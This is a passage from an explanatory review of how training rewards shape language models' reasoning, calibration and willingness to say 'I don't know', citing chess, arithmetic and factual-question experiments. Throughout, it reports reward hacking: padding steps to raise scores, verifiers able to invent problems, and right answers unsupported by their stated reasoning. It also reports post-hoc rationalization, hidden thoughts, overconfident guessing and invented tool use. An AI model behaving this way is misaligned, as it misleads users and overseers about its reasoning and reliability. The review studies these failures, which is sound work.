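| Move consistent with the model's own analysis | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |
| Average error in the chance of winning, in percentage points | 31.0 | 45.2 | 21.8 |
| Continuation moves that match Stockfish's | 32.3% | 18.3% | 37.6% |
| Captures described correctly | 39.9% | 21.5% | 61.5% |
| Checks identified | 65.1% | 93.6% | 98.8% |
| Different moves analysed per position | 2.2 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

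Rewarding only the answer more than doubled accuracy but damaged most of the written analysis. In more than a quarter of positions, the model recommended a move that its own figures did not favour. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs did much worse, and its consistency fell from 97.8% to 31.2%. Step rewards raised it to 98.5%. The error in the estimated chance of winning is large partly because the researchers count each missing estimate as 100 points off.

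Step rewards barely changed how often Qwen3-8B found the best move. The recovery in consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers rewarded consistency itself. For a more independent test, they asked three other language models to rate the written analyses. The model trained with step rewards scored 3.4 out of 5, while an equally accurate model trained only on answers scored 2.6. That comparison somewhat favours step rewards, because the ratings included clarity and fluency and the answer-only model had never learned the orderly format.

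The extra checks added little time because Stockfish had analysed every training position in advance. A training step took about 630 seconds, compared with 610 for the answer reward alone. Kim and colleagues also tried using a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge the reasoning. This made training about 25% slower, and two other judges rated the resulting analyses lower than those produced after training with the rule-based checks. The model trained this way had started thinking out loud, which GPT-4o-mini may have mistaken for careful reasoning.

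### Rewarding steps in arithmetic

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K with a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. The program checked each calculation and whether the final answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning. Rewarding only the answer raised accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of solutions whose answer matched their reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. Since 37.9% of solutions had an answer that didn't match their reasoning and only 24.0% had a wrong answer, at least 13.9% must have given a right answer that their reasoning did not lead to.

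Adding step rewards kept accuracy at 76.3% and raised the matching share to 88.9%. It also raised the share of arithmetic statements that were correct to 90.5%, from 65.8% with outcome-only training. The detailed results show that outcome-only training slightly improved the arithmetic, from 63.8% to 65.8%, although the abstract describes it as making the arithmetic worse. Outcome-only training did weaken the connection between the reasoning and the answer.

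In a study of an even smaller model, step rewards raised accuracy but seem to have made the reasoning worse. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with five different rewards. Their process reward is the share of the model's steps that match a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty if the model writes more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. Training on this reward alone gave 63.73% accuracy, compared with 53.75% for the outcome reward alone. The reference calculations normally end with the answer, so the process reward also partly reflects the outcome.

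Palandye and colleagues examined the reasoning on 45 of the test questions. Only 22% of the process-only model's solutions were logically well formed from start to finish, compared with 40% of the outcome-only model's. The process-only solutions were also much too long, differing from the reference length by an average of 6.5 steps, and some repeated themselves. In their abstract, the researchers nevertheless credit process rewards with sounder steps.

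The form of the reward could explain the padding. Suppose the reference has four steps and the model gets three right and one wrong, for a score of 0.75. If the program gives credit for repeats, the model can stay within the length limit and raise its score to 5/6, or 0.83, by writing two of the correct steps again, without fixing the wrong one.

A mixture of 90% process and 10% outcome reward gave 61.1% accuracy and the best reasoning, with 60% of solutions well formed. The reverse mixture reached 49.3% accuracy, below the outcome reward alone. The researchers trained each version once, so some of these differences may be due to chance, and 45 questions are too few to measure the quality of reasoning well. Still, in both this study and the one on chess, rewarding steps and answers together produced the soundest reasoning.

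### What final answers can teach in theory

Good step labels are expensive, so developers would like to know whether a model could learn the same thing from enough checked final answers. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that it can under certain conditions. An algorithm can look for step scores whose sums match the total rewards of many solutions, and then train the model on those scores. This is like working out the prices in a shop from receipts that show only the total, since many receipts for different baskets narrow down the price of each item.

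Their theorem limits how far the estimated scores can mislead when they are used to predict a model's average total reward:

error ≤ constant × H^1.5 × √(C × log(M/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, n is the number of solutions in the data, M is the number of scoring rules considered, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio of how often the new model takes a step in a given situation to how often the old model, which produced the data, took it there. If the old model took some step 1% of the time and the new one takes it 20% of the time, C is at least 20.

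The error grows with H^1.5, where H is the number of steps, and shrinks with the square root of n, the amount of data. Doubling the number of steps therefore requires at most eight times as much data for the same guarantee. Earlier analyses suggested that far more data would be needed, because they compared the probabilities of whole solutions. If a new model is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 30 steps, it is about a billion times (2³⁰) as likely to produce the whole solution, and the data requirement in those analyses grows with that ratio.

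The proof has three main assumptions: the data cover the situations that the new model will reach, the true scoring rule is among the M candidates, and the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. Ordinary language models fit the first assumption badly. In many problems, different routes lead to the same situation, so data from one route helps with the others. But a language model's situation is all the text so far, so two solutions that differ in one early word never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing a related training method, that covering single steps then becomes about as demanding as covering whole solutions. The theorem still holds, but C can be so large that the guarantee is of little use.

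The third assumption matters more for soundness. In the pharmacy example, the lucky solution earns the full outcome reward even though two of its three steps are false, so its outcome is not the sum of its correct steps. The theorem is about how well a model can learn to earn the outcome reward and does not guarantee that the steps will be true. It is compatible with the chess results, in which two models found the best move equally often but differed greatly in their analysis.

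Rewards for final answers can also be much less informative than rewards for each step. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a type of problem in which a learner that sees only outcomes needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the problem's dimension, d. With step rewards, the number grows roughly as d². The paper also finds that the two kinds of reward are almost equally informative under another coverage condition, so neither result settles whether step rewards are more informative for language models.

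Jia and colleagues also examine how to make step rewards from final answers. They prove that rewarding a step by how often trial completions from it succeed can lead to a worse model, and that rewarding the change in the chance of success is safer. If the model succeeds 60% of the time before a step and 75% of the time after it, that step should get 0.15. Rewarding the full 0.75 counts the same chance of success again at every later step.

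### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards

DeepSeek tried process rewards early in the development of DeepSeek-R1 and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists the reasons. It is hard to say where one step ends and the next begins outside tidy subjects such as arithmetic, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right. Using a model as the judge, the company wrote, "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model in training learns to score well without doing the task well. The judge then needs retraining, which takes computing power and complicates the whole process.

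These objections apply mostly to learned judges. For the same reasons, *DeepSeek-R1* also rejects learned judges of final answers for reasoning tasks, and relies on fixed rules and program tests. The chess experiment avoided a learned judge by checking claims against rules and stored engine results. This works only where a program can check the claims, which rules out most medical and legal reasoning. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the same choice between outcome rewards, which are reliable but don't assess individual steps, and learned step scores, which are detailed but can be biased or gamed.

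With outcome rewards, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. This doesn't show that its reasoning became sounder. DeepSeek's account of its failed attempts is also one team's experience, without a controlled comparison. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For the later DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This rewarded a feature of the written reasoning, though not its correctness. It made the reasoning easier to read and slightly lowered performance.

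Ten months after DeepSeek-R1, a team at the same company, including several of R1's developers, argued against relying on final answers. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) note that models rewarded for correct final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and accepted proofs with obvious flaws. Many mathematical tasks also have no final number to check. The team therefore trained a verifier to read a whole proof, list its problems and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. A second verifier checked that the problems were real, because the first could otherwise get full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the problems.

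The proof writer also had to assess its own work, and its reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

During training, a worthless proof can earn a reward of 0.24 if the model rates it as worthless, but it earns nothing if the model rates it as perfect. The model trained this way solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, with human experts marking the proofs. Training alone doesn't explain the Putnam score, which also depended on a large search in which the model wrote many proofs and checked each one up to 64 times.

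Shao and colleagues used a learned verifier despite the need for retraining, which the DeepSeek-R1 project had counted against learned judges. As the proof writer improved, they kept retraining the verifier on new proofs that were hard to judge. This suggests that a developer with the resources for continued retraining can manage reward hacking in mathematics. The verifier judges complete arguments, so it also avoids the problem of dividing reasoning into steps.

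### Do the written steps produce the answer?

A solution can be correct at every step and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. The chess model, for instance, might choose a move first and then give it the highest chance of winning. The analysis would be consistent, but a reader would learn little from checking it about why the model chose the move.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied an extreme case, in which the model sees the answer before it writes the reasoning. Developers do this on purpose to create training examples from questions with known answers. The researchers counted how many of the answer's distinctive words appeared in the reasoning. They also measured how strongly the answer guided the writing:

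dependence = uncertainty about the next token without the answer − uncertainty with the answer

This is an average over all the tokens in the reasoning. If seeing the answer makes each next token much easier to predict, the reasoning depends heavily on the answer, even if the answer never appears in it.

Telling Qwen3-4B-Thinking not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the overlap in words but increased the dependence. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid it. A better method was to have the model first write an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", and then fill it in. Models trained on reasoning of this kind scored up to 10 points higher than those trained on reasoning written under the instruction to hide the answer.

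Reasoning can therefore look more independent while becoming less so. Similarly, penalising unwanted thoughts during training can teach a model not to write them down. The experiment doesn't measure how often models justify an answer after the fact in normal use, when nobody has given them the answer.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested whether the written steps matter in ordinary addition. Adding 47 and 38 starts with 7 + 8 = 15, which puts 5 in the units column and carries 1 to the tens. The correct carries are known, so a researcher can check whether the model has them and what happens when it loses access to them. Dalton compared Olmo-3-7B-Instruct at three stages of training: after it had learned from example answers, after it had learned from pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and after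 reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

The model's reasoning became more useful after the last stage of training. Writing out the steps raised the final model's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points over giving the answer alone, while the earlier versions had no statistically significant gain. Dalton also gave each version the reasoning the others had written. All three were more accurate with the final model's text than with text from the earlier stages, and they used any given text about equally well. Reinforcement learning seems to have improved the reasoning the model writes more than its ability to use reasoning.

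To test whether the model uses particular sentences, Dalton prevented it from looking back at them as it continued. Hiding the sentence that applied a carry did about as much harm as hiding a random one. Hiding both that sentence and the one before it, where the model had worked out the carry, hurt the final model more than hiding a random pair. When only the later sentence was hidden, the model had apparently recovered the carry from the earlier one. Hiding a single sentence can therefore make it look unnecessary even though the model relies on the information in it.

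However, the written text isn't a complete record of the calculation. Simple statistical tools could recover the carries from the model's internal activity about equally well before and after reinforcement learning, but it is unclear how the model uses this information. When Dalton tried to change a carry inside the final model, the answer changed as arithmetic predicts in only 12.5% of 64 cases with one method and in none with another. Hiding the pairs of sentences also disturbed other digits and sometimes stopped the model from finishing, so the harm did not come from the missing carry alone.

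These results come from one family of models and only from answers that the model completed. The training stages also used different data, so the improvement may not be due to the rewards. The results still help explain why outcome rewards damaged the chess analysis but not the addition. In long addition, writing down a carry makes the right answer easier to reach, so rewarding right answers also rewards good working. A chess model can find a good move without accurately estimating the chance of winning, so an outcome reward does little to make that estimate accurate. If this is right, step rewards should matter most for claims that readers want but that don't help the model reach the right answer.

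### Explanations that hide mistakes

Most people read a model's reasoning to decide whether to trust its answer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well explanations help with that decision. They showed answers with explanations to raters, mostly other language models, who judged whether each answer was right. Simple accuracy would be a poor measure, because if a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer scores 90% without catching any errors. The researchers therefore sorted the answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without the explanation. They then averaged the raters' accuracy over the groups, so that accepting every answer scores 0.5.

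Training made the models much more accurate but did not make their errors easier to spot. Tulu3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 56 percentage points from the untrained model to the final version. The score for its explanations peaked after it had learned from example answers and fell after preference training, with the largest fall on wrong answers. Of the wrong answers that had fooled a rater who saw only the answer, raters with the explanation caught 72% before preference training and 60% after it. Preference training may make all explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers, and so remove clues to the errors.

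Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to give explanations that were less helpful for finding errors. This may be partly because strong models make fewer obvious mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder to detect. The study did not compare outcome rewards with step rewards, so it does not show whether rewarding correct steps in training would help readers.

In a small test, explanations did not help human readers judge answers more accurately. Nineteen undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems and were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. They were good enough at mathematics to check many answers themselves. Explanations did help the language-model raters when they had to respond without reasoning of their own, raising their accuracy from 55% to 85%. A patient who can't check an answer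 about warfarin is in a similar position to these raters and may depend more on the explanation, whether or not it is sound.

Zhu and colleagues tried several ways to make errors easier to spot. Rewriting explanations in a different style did not help, nor did adding words that expressed the model's confidence. Explanations improved only when they included information from elsewhere. For mathematics, the model compared its solution with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the explanation to mention any disagreement. For factual questions, the new explanation included the results of an external fact-check.

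## Does training a model to reason make it more honest about what it does not know?

A model could help readers by saying when it doesn't know. Written reasoning alone does little to encourage this, and training that rewards only right answers tends to remove doubt that the model would otherwise express. Developers get better results by changing the reward, either to score "I don't know" above a wrong answer or to score the model's stated confidence.

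### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first says "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets four of the 40 right and scores 64, so it ranks higher despite giving 36 false answers.

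Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading guide suggests that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. Developers compete on these benchmarks, so they have a reason to train models that guess.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation:

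average score for answering = p − (1 − p) × k

Here p is the chance that the answer is right, and k is the number of points a wrong answer loses. "I don't know" still scores 0, so answering raises the expected score only when p is greater than k / (1 + k). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for 3 points, and 90% for 9 points. If a wrong answer about warfarin does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

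Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the confidence threshold in the instructions for each question. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, whether a cautious model outscores a bold one depends on how high the penalty happens to be, and neither model is better in general. They also want the popular benchmarks to adopt the penalty, because a few specialised honesty tests would have little influence compared with all the tests that reward guessing.

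This argument about incentives assumes that a model has a usable estimate of p. Some evidence suggests that models start out with one. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning but less closely afterwards.

### What reasoning can and can't work out

A model can avoid some errors by writing out its working when the question contains the information it needs. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word letter by letter and found the single D.

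A birthday is different because a model can't work it out from other facts. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Their theory predicts that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only learned to continue text will invent at least about a fifth of the birthdays it gives. More reasoning can't supply the missing dates, though it could in principle help the model notice that it doesn't know them.

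This distinction helps reconcile two 2025 studies that seem to contradict each other. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models* compared models' medical answers with and without written reasoning and found that reasoning reduced false content in 86.4% of the comparisons. *The Reasoning Trap* found that as reinforcement learning improved models' reasoning and task scores, the models also invented tool use more often. A tool is a program that a model can call, such as a calculator or a search engine.

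The two studies used very different tasks. A medical question usually has a right answer, and a model that works through the facts is more likely to reach it. *The Reasoning Trap* gave models requests for which they had either no tool or only unsuitable ones, so the right response was to say that the request was impossible. Reasoning may well help a model find an answer that exists and make it less likely to stop when there is none. Neither study tested that explanation directly, and they used different models.

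The medical study asked existing models to write out their reasoning, while *The Reasoning Trap* mainly studied training. That difference does not by itself explain the conflict, because *The Reasoning Trap* also found more invented tool use when models merely switched from direct answers to step-by-step thinking. The 86.4% figure is the share of comparisons in which reasoning helped, not the amount by which false content fell.

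Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, asked the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct how likely its answers were to be wrong. With no extra training, written reasoning reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 42 to 34 percentage points on general-knowledge questions, and from 32 to 22 points on school mathematics. Even a gap of 22 points is too large for anyone who has to rely on these estimates.

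### Rewarding "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the incentive argument by training the same models with different rewards. Their ordinary reward gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know". The TruthRL reward differs only in giving 0 for "I don't know".

Both versions use GRPO, the algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. Suppose a model writes eight answers, of which two are right, three are wrong and three are "I don't know". Under the TruthRL reward, the average score is −0.125. "I don't know" scores 0, which is above the average, so training makes it more likely. If four answers are right, one is wrong and three are "I don't know", the average is 0.375 and training makes "I don't know" less likely. Training therefore encourages abstention when wrong answers outnumber right ones and discourages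 it when right answers outnumber wrong ones.

The ordinary reward can't teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer, because it scores both −1. If a group contains only these two kinds of response, training favors neither. If the group also contains a right answer, training makes both less likely to the same degree.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over four sets of factual questions. For the results in the lower half, the model also received documents from a search.

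| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right answers among those given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents: none | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| No documents: ordinary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 37% |
| No documents: TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| With documents: none | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| With documents: ordinary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% |
| With documents: TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |

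The ordinary reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated "I don't know". Without documents, it also raised the share of wrong answers by ten percentage points, because the model guessed where it had abstained before. This is good evidence for the argument about incentives, since the two trained versions differ mainly in how the reward treats abstention.

Training with TruthRL reduces wrong answers by much more than it reduces right ones. Compared with the ordinary reward, it prevented between 3.4 and 7.5 wrong answers for every right answer lost, depending on the model and whether the model had documents. The trade-off was clearest in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without documents, which declined to answer 68.5% of the questions after TruthRL training. It answered 12.9% wrongly, compared with 70.6% under the ordinary reward, and 18.6% correctly, compared with 28.6%.

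Developers can set a different level of caution by changing the reward for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" scores a, answering pays when

p > (1 + a) / 2

TruthRL sets a at 0, which gives a threshold of 50%. Setting a at 0.5 would give a threshold of 75%, and −0.5 would give 25%. The ordinary reward sets a at −1 and has no threshold.

A model that followed the 50% rule perfectly would get at least half of its answers right on any set of questions. The trained models did not do this on MuSiQue, where each question requires several linked facts. Without documents, Llama answered 8.2% of these questions correctly and 16.0% wrongly. TruthRL made the model much more cautious, but it still overestimated its chances of being right on hard questions.

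An older method, R-Tuning, trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it can't answer. In the version Wei and colleagues tested, the model attempts each training question 256 times. If every attempt fails, the developers make "I don't know" the correct response and train the model to imitate it. Without documents, Qwen trained with R-Tuning answered only 9.8% of questions correctly and 11.3% incorrectly. That is nearly the same error rate as with TruthRL, but about half as many correct answers. Llama trained with R-Tuning was less cautious and answered 33.5% of questions incorrectly.

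The untrained Llama model already had some information about its own limits. On one benchmark, taking a majority vote over more of its samples reduced wrong answers and increased both right answers and abstentions. After ordinary training, abstentions stayed close to zero however many samples the researchers took. So a consistency check on finished answers may also become less useful after this kind of training.

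### Rewarding accurate confidence

Abstention is a crude way to express doubt. Someone choosing a film may be happy with an answer that is 60% likely to be right, while someone taking warfarin is not. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer together with its confidence. They call the method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Its reward is

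reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to judge predictions of rain.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it says 60%, a right answer earns 1 − 0.4², or 0.84, and a wrong one earns −0.6², or −0.36. The average is 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If it claims certainty, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, for an average of only 0.20. More generally, when the true chance is p and the stated confidence is q,

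average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second part is zero when the model states its true chance of being right. The remaining part, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties. Without the second property, it might be easier for a model to give answers that are certainly wrong and state 0% confidence in them.

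The logarithmic score, another common measure of forecasts, can favor deliberately wrong answers because its penalties have no limit. If it is added to the reward for correctness, a model that has a 60% chance of being right and states its confidence honestly earns an average of 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4, or about −0.07. It would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0.

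Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. For a third of the questions they removed one of the two relevant paragraphs, and for another third they removed both, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six benchmarks it had not been trained on, covering mathematics, science, common sense and trivia. The confidence gap in the table is the average difference, in percentage points, between stated confidence and accuracy.

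| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA confidence gap | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

Rewarding only correctness reduced the calibration gap on HotpotQA from 53 to 37 points because the model got more answers right. With 63% accuracy, a model that claimed certainty in every answer would have the same 37-point gap. On the unfamiliar questions, accuracy was 53.9% and the gap was 46 points, which also matches constant certainty almost exactly. Right answers did not tend to have higher stated confidence than wrong ones, which supports this reading and means users could not use the model's confidence to tell which answers were right.

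RLCR reduced the HotpotQA gap to 3 points but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Its confidence also helped somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time on HotpotQA and 68% on the unfamiliar benchmarks. Many wrong answers therefore still come with fairly high confidence, even though the average gap is small.

The second model in the table checks outputs by reading each question and answer and estimating the chance that the answer is right. It did nearly as well as RLCR on average confidence, but on unfamiliar questions it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 58%. It also requires a second large model for every answer. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may carry over better to unfamiliar questions because the model can use what it worked out while answering, although they did not isolate that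 cause.

With RLCR, the developer decides how confident the model must be for its answer to be shown. A quiz app could show every answer above 40% confidence, while a pharmacy's chatbot could send everything below 95% to a pharmacist. TruthRL builds one threshold into the model, so changing it requires retraining. Both methods add little delay, since the model only has to write a confidence score or a short refusal.

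### Confidence in unfamiliar subjects

A gap of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is a serious weakness, because users also ask about subjects outside the training data. Jenane and colleagues found a larger gap when they generated the answers first and used reinforcement learning only to improve the model's estimate of whether each answer was wrong. With a reward based on the Brier score, training reduced the gap on general-knowledge questions from 42 to 16 points. On school mathematics, which was not in the training data, the gap rose slightly from 32 to 33 points, well above the 22 points that written reasoning achieved without training.

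The training did improve how well the model's confidence separated right from wrong answers in mathematics, from 54% to 67%, but the confidence numbers themselves were far off. A developer with a few hundred labelled mathematics answers could probably correct them, but nobody can do that for every subject in advance.

Jenane and colleagues got better results by training the model to predict a different target, a probability of error calculated from how much the meaning varied among several sampled answers. The trained model's gap was 7 points on general knowledge and 3 points on school mathematics. In effect, it learned to estimate the result of a consistency check without generating the extra answers, so it is much faster to use. It probably also shares the check's main weakness of missing errors the model repeats every time.

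Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, published in October, have the model state two kinds of confidence, one in its answer and one in its reasoning. Their reward starts with the RLCR reward and subtracts a further penalty:

if the answer is right: w₁ × (answer confidence − reasoning confidence)²

if the answer is wrong: w₂ × (reasoning confidence)²

The weights w₁ and w₂ set the size of the penalties. A model that answers correctly still loses points if it reports low confidence in its reasoning but high confidence in the answer. A model that reports high confidence in its reasoning and answers incorrectly loses points twice.

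The added penalty in RL-ARC encourages slight underconfidence. Under RLCR, a model with a 60% chance of being right earns the highest expected reward when it reports 60% confidence. Under RL-ARC with both weights at 0.5, the best report is about 54%, because lower confidence also reduces the added penalty. The underconfidence may be useful in practice, since models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but it means that the proof for RLCR does not apply to RL-ARC.

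Lee and Lee trained the newer Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning and on factual questions. Rewarding only correctness lowered its accuracy on these unfamiliar tasks from 51.4% to 47.2% and widened the confidence gap from 34 to 48 points. RLCR kept accuracy at 51.0% with a gap of 22 points, and RL-ARC reached 51.6% with a gap of 17. On mathematics, RLCR and RL-ARC were almost equal, with gaps of 16 and 15 points and accuracies within 0.2 points.

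RLCR reduced accuracy more in another model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Its mathematics accuracy was 59.5% with the correctness reward, 52.1% with RLCR and 56.7% with RL-ARC. The proof that good calibration need not reduce accuracy applies to the best possible outcome of training, and real training runs can fall short of it. Lee and Lee's main contribution may be that RL-ARC recovers most of the accuracy lost with RLCR while narrowing the gap.

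RL-ARC does not check whether the reasoning is sound. The model supplies both confidence figures, and the reward compares them only with each other and with the final answer. As with an ordinary outcome reward, a right answer reached through a false step can still earn the maximum if the model is fully confident in both.

### How often current models guess

All of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For the leading commercial models, the best recent evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in areas such as law, health, business and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a hallucination rate:

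hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum reasoning effort. In October, the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put it at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

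GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% means that it gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly. The rate leaves out every question the model got right, so it does not mean that 59% of all its answers are false. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of 0%. One of the lowest rates on the current list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that is unlikely to know much.

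The test's net score is more informative, because it subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, has the highest net score, at 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must answer about 12% incorrectly. That implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. Some figures in the table are approximate because they were calculated from published figures in the same way.

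| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | 12% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 65% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | 2% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it knows more. The choice between Fable and Gemini 4 Carbon depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable has the higher net score, which gives right and wrong answers equal and opposite weight. If a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good, Carbon is the better choice, even though it answers far fewer questions correctly.

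The rates have not fallen steadily as models have improved. On an earlier version of the test, the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so a developer can greatly reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. On the current version, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, GPT-6 Astra's rate is 50%, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a rate nine points higher.

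More reasoning on each question can also increase guessing. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. This is one model, and the extra effort may also have produced more right answers. But both settings presumably use the same parameters, so the longer reasoning itself seems to have led the model to attempt more questions it could not answer.

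## What is gained by restricting how a model may reason or answer?

A restriction limits what the model can write, whereas training makes false answers less likely. The weakest restriction fixes only the form of an answer. Stronger ones make the model work from supplied documents, leave calculations to a program, or write its argument in a language that a computer can check. Stronger restrictions rule out more kinds of error but suit fewer questions.

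### Forbidding tokens

Software often has to read a model's answers, so developers ask for a fixed format such as JSON, which labels each piece of data. Grammar-constrained decoding enforces the format by removing forbidden tokens and scaling up the rest, as in the earlier example of a chatbot's first word, but at every token:

new probability = old probability / total old probability of the allowed tokens

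Suppose a pharmacy's form accepts only "Yes." or "No.", and someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with warfarin. Without this restriction, the model starts with "Yes" 50% of the time, "No" 40% of the time and something else 10% of the time. It stops after "No" 90% of the time, but after "Yes" it stops only 20% of the time and usually adds "if your doctor has agreed".

The program first removes "something else", which raises the probability of "Yes" from 50% to 56% (0.50/0.90) and of "No" from 40% to 44%. After either word, it allows only a full stop.

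| Answer | Without the restriction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | 10% | 56% |
| "Yes, if your doctor has agreed." | 40% | 0% |
| "No." | 36% | 44% |
| "No, unless your doctor has agreed." | 4% | 0% |
| Anything that starts differently | 10% | 0% |

Every answer now fits the form, but the share that agrees with NHS advice has dropped from at least 80% to 44%. The program blocked the word "if" only after the model had already written "Yes". *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes this weakness in the method, which looks only one token ahead and ignores where the remaining choices lead. Choosing among complete answers that fit the form would give "No." 78% of the time (36 out of 46), but longer answers have too many possibilities to do this exactly.

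### Do strict formats weaken reasoning?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that strict formats may hinder reasoning but can help with classification, where the model picks from a fixed list. The company dottxt, which makes software for constrained decoding, replied that the comparison was unfair.

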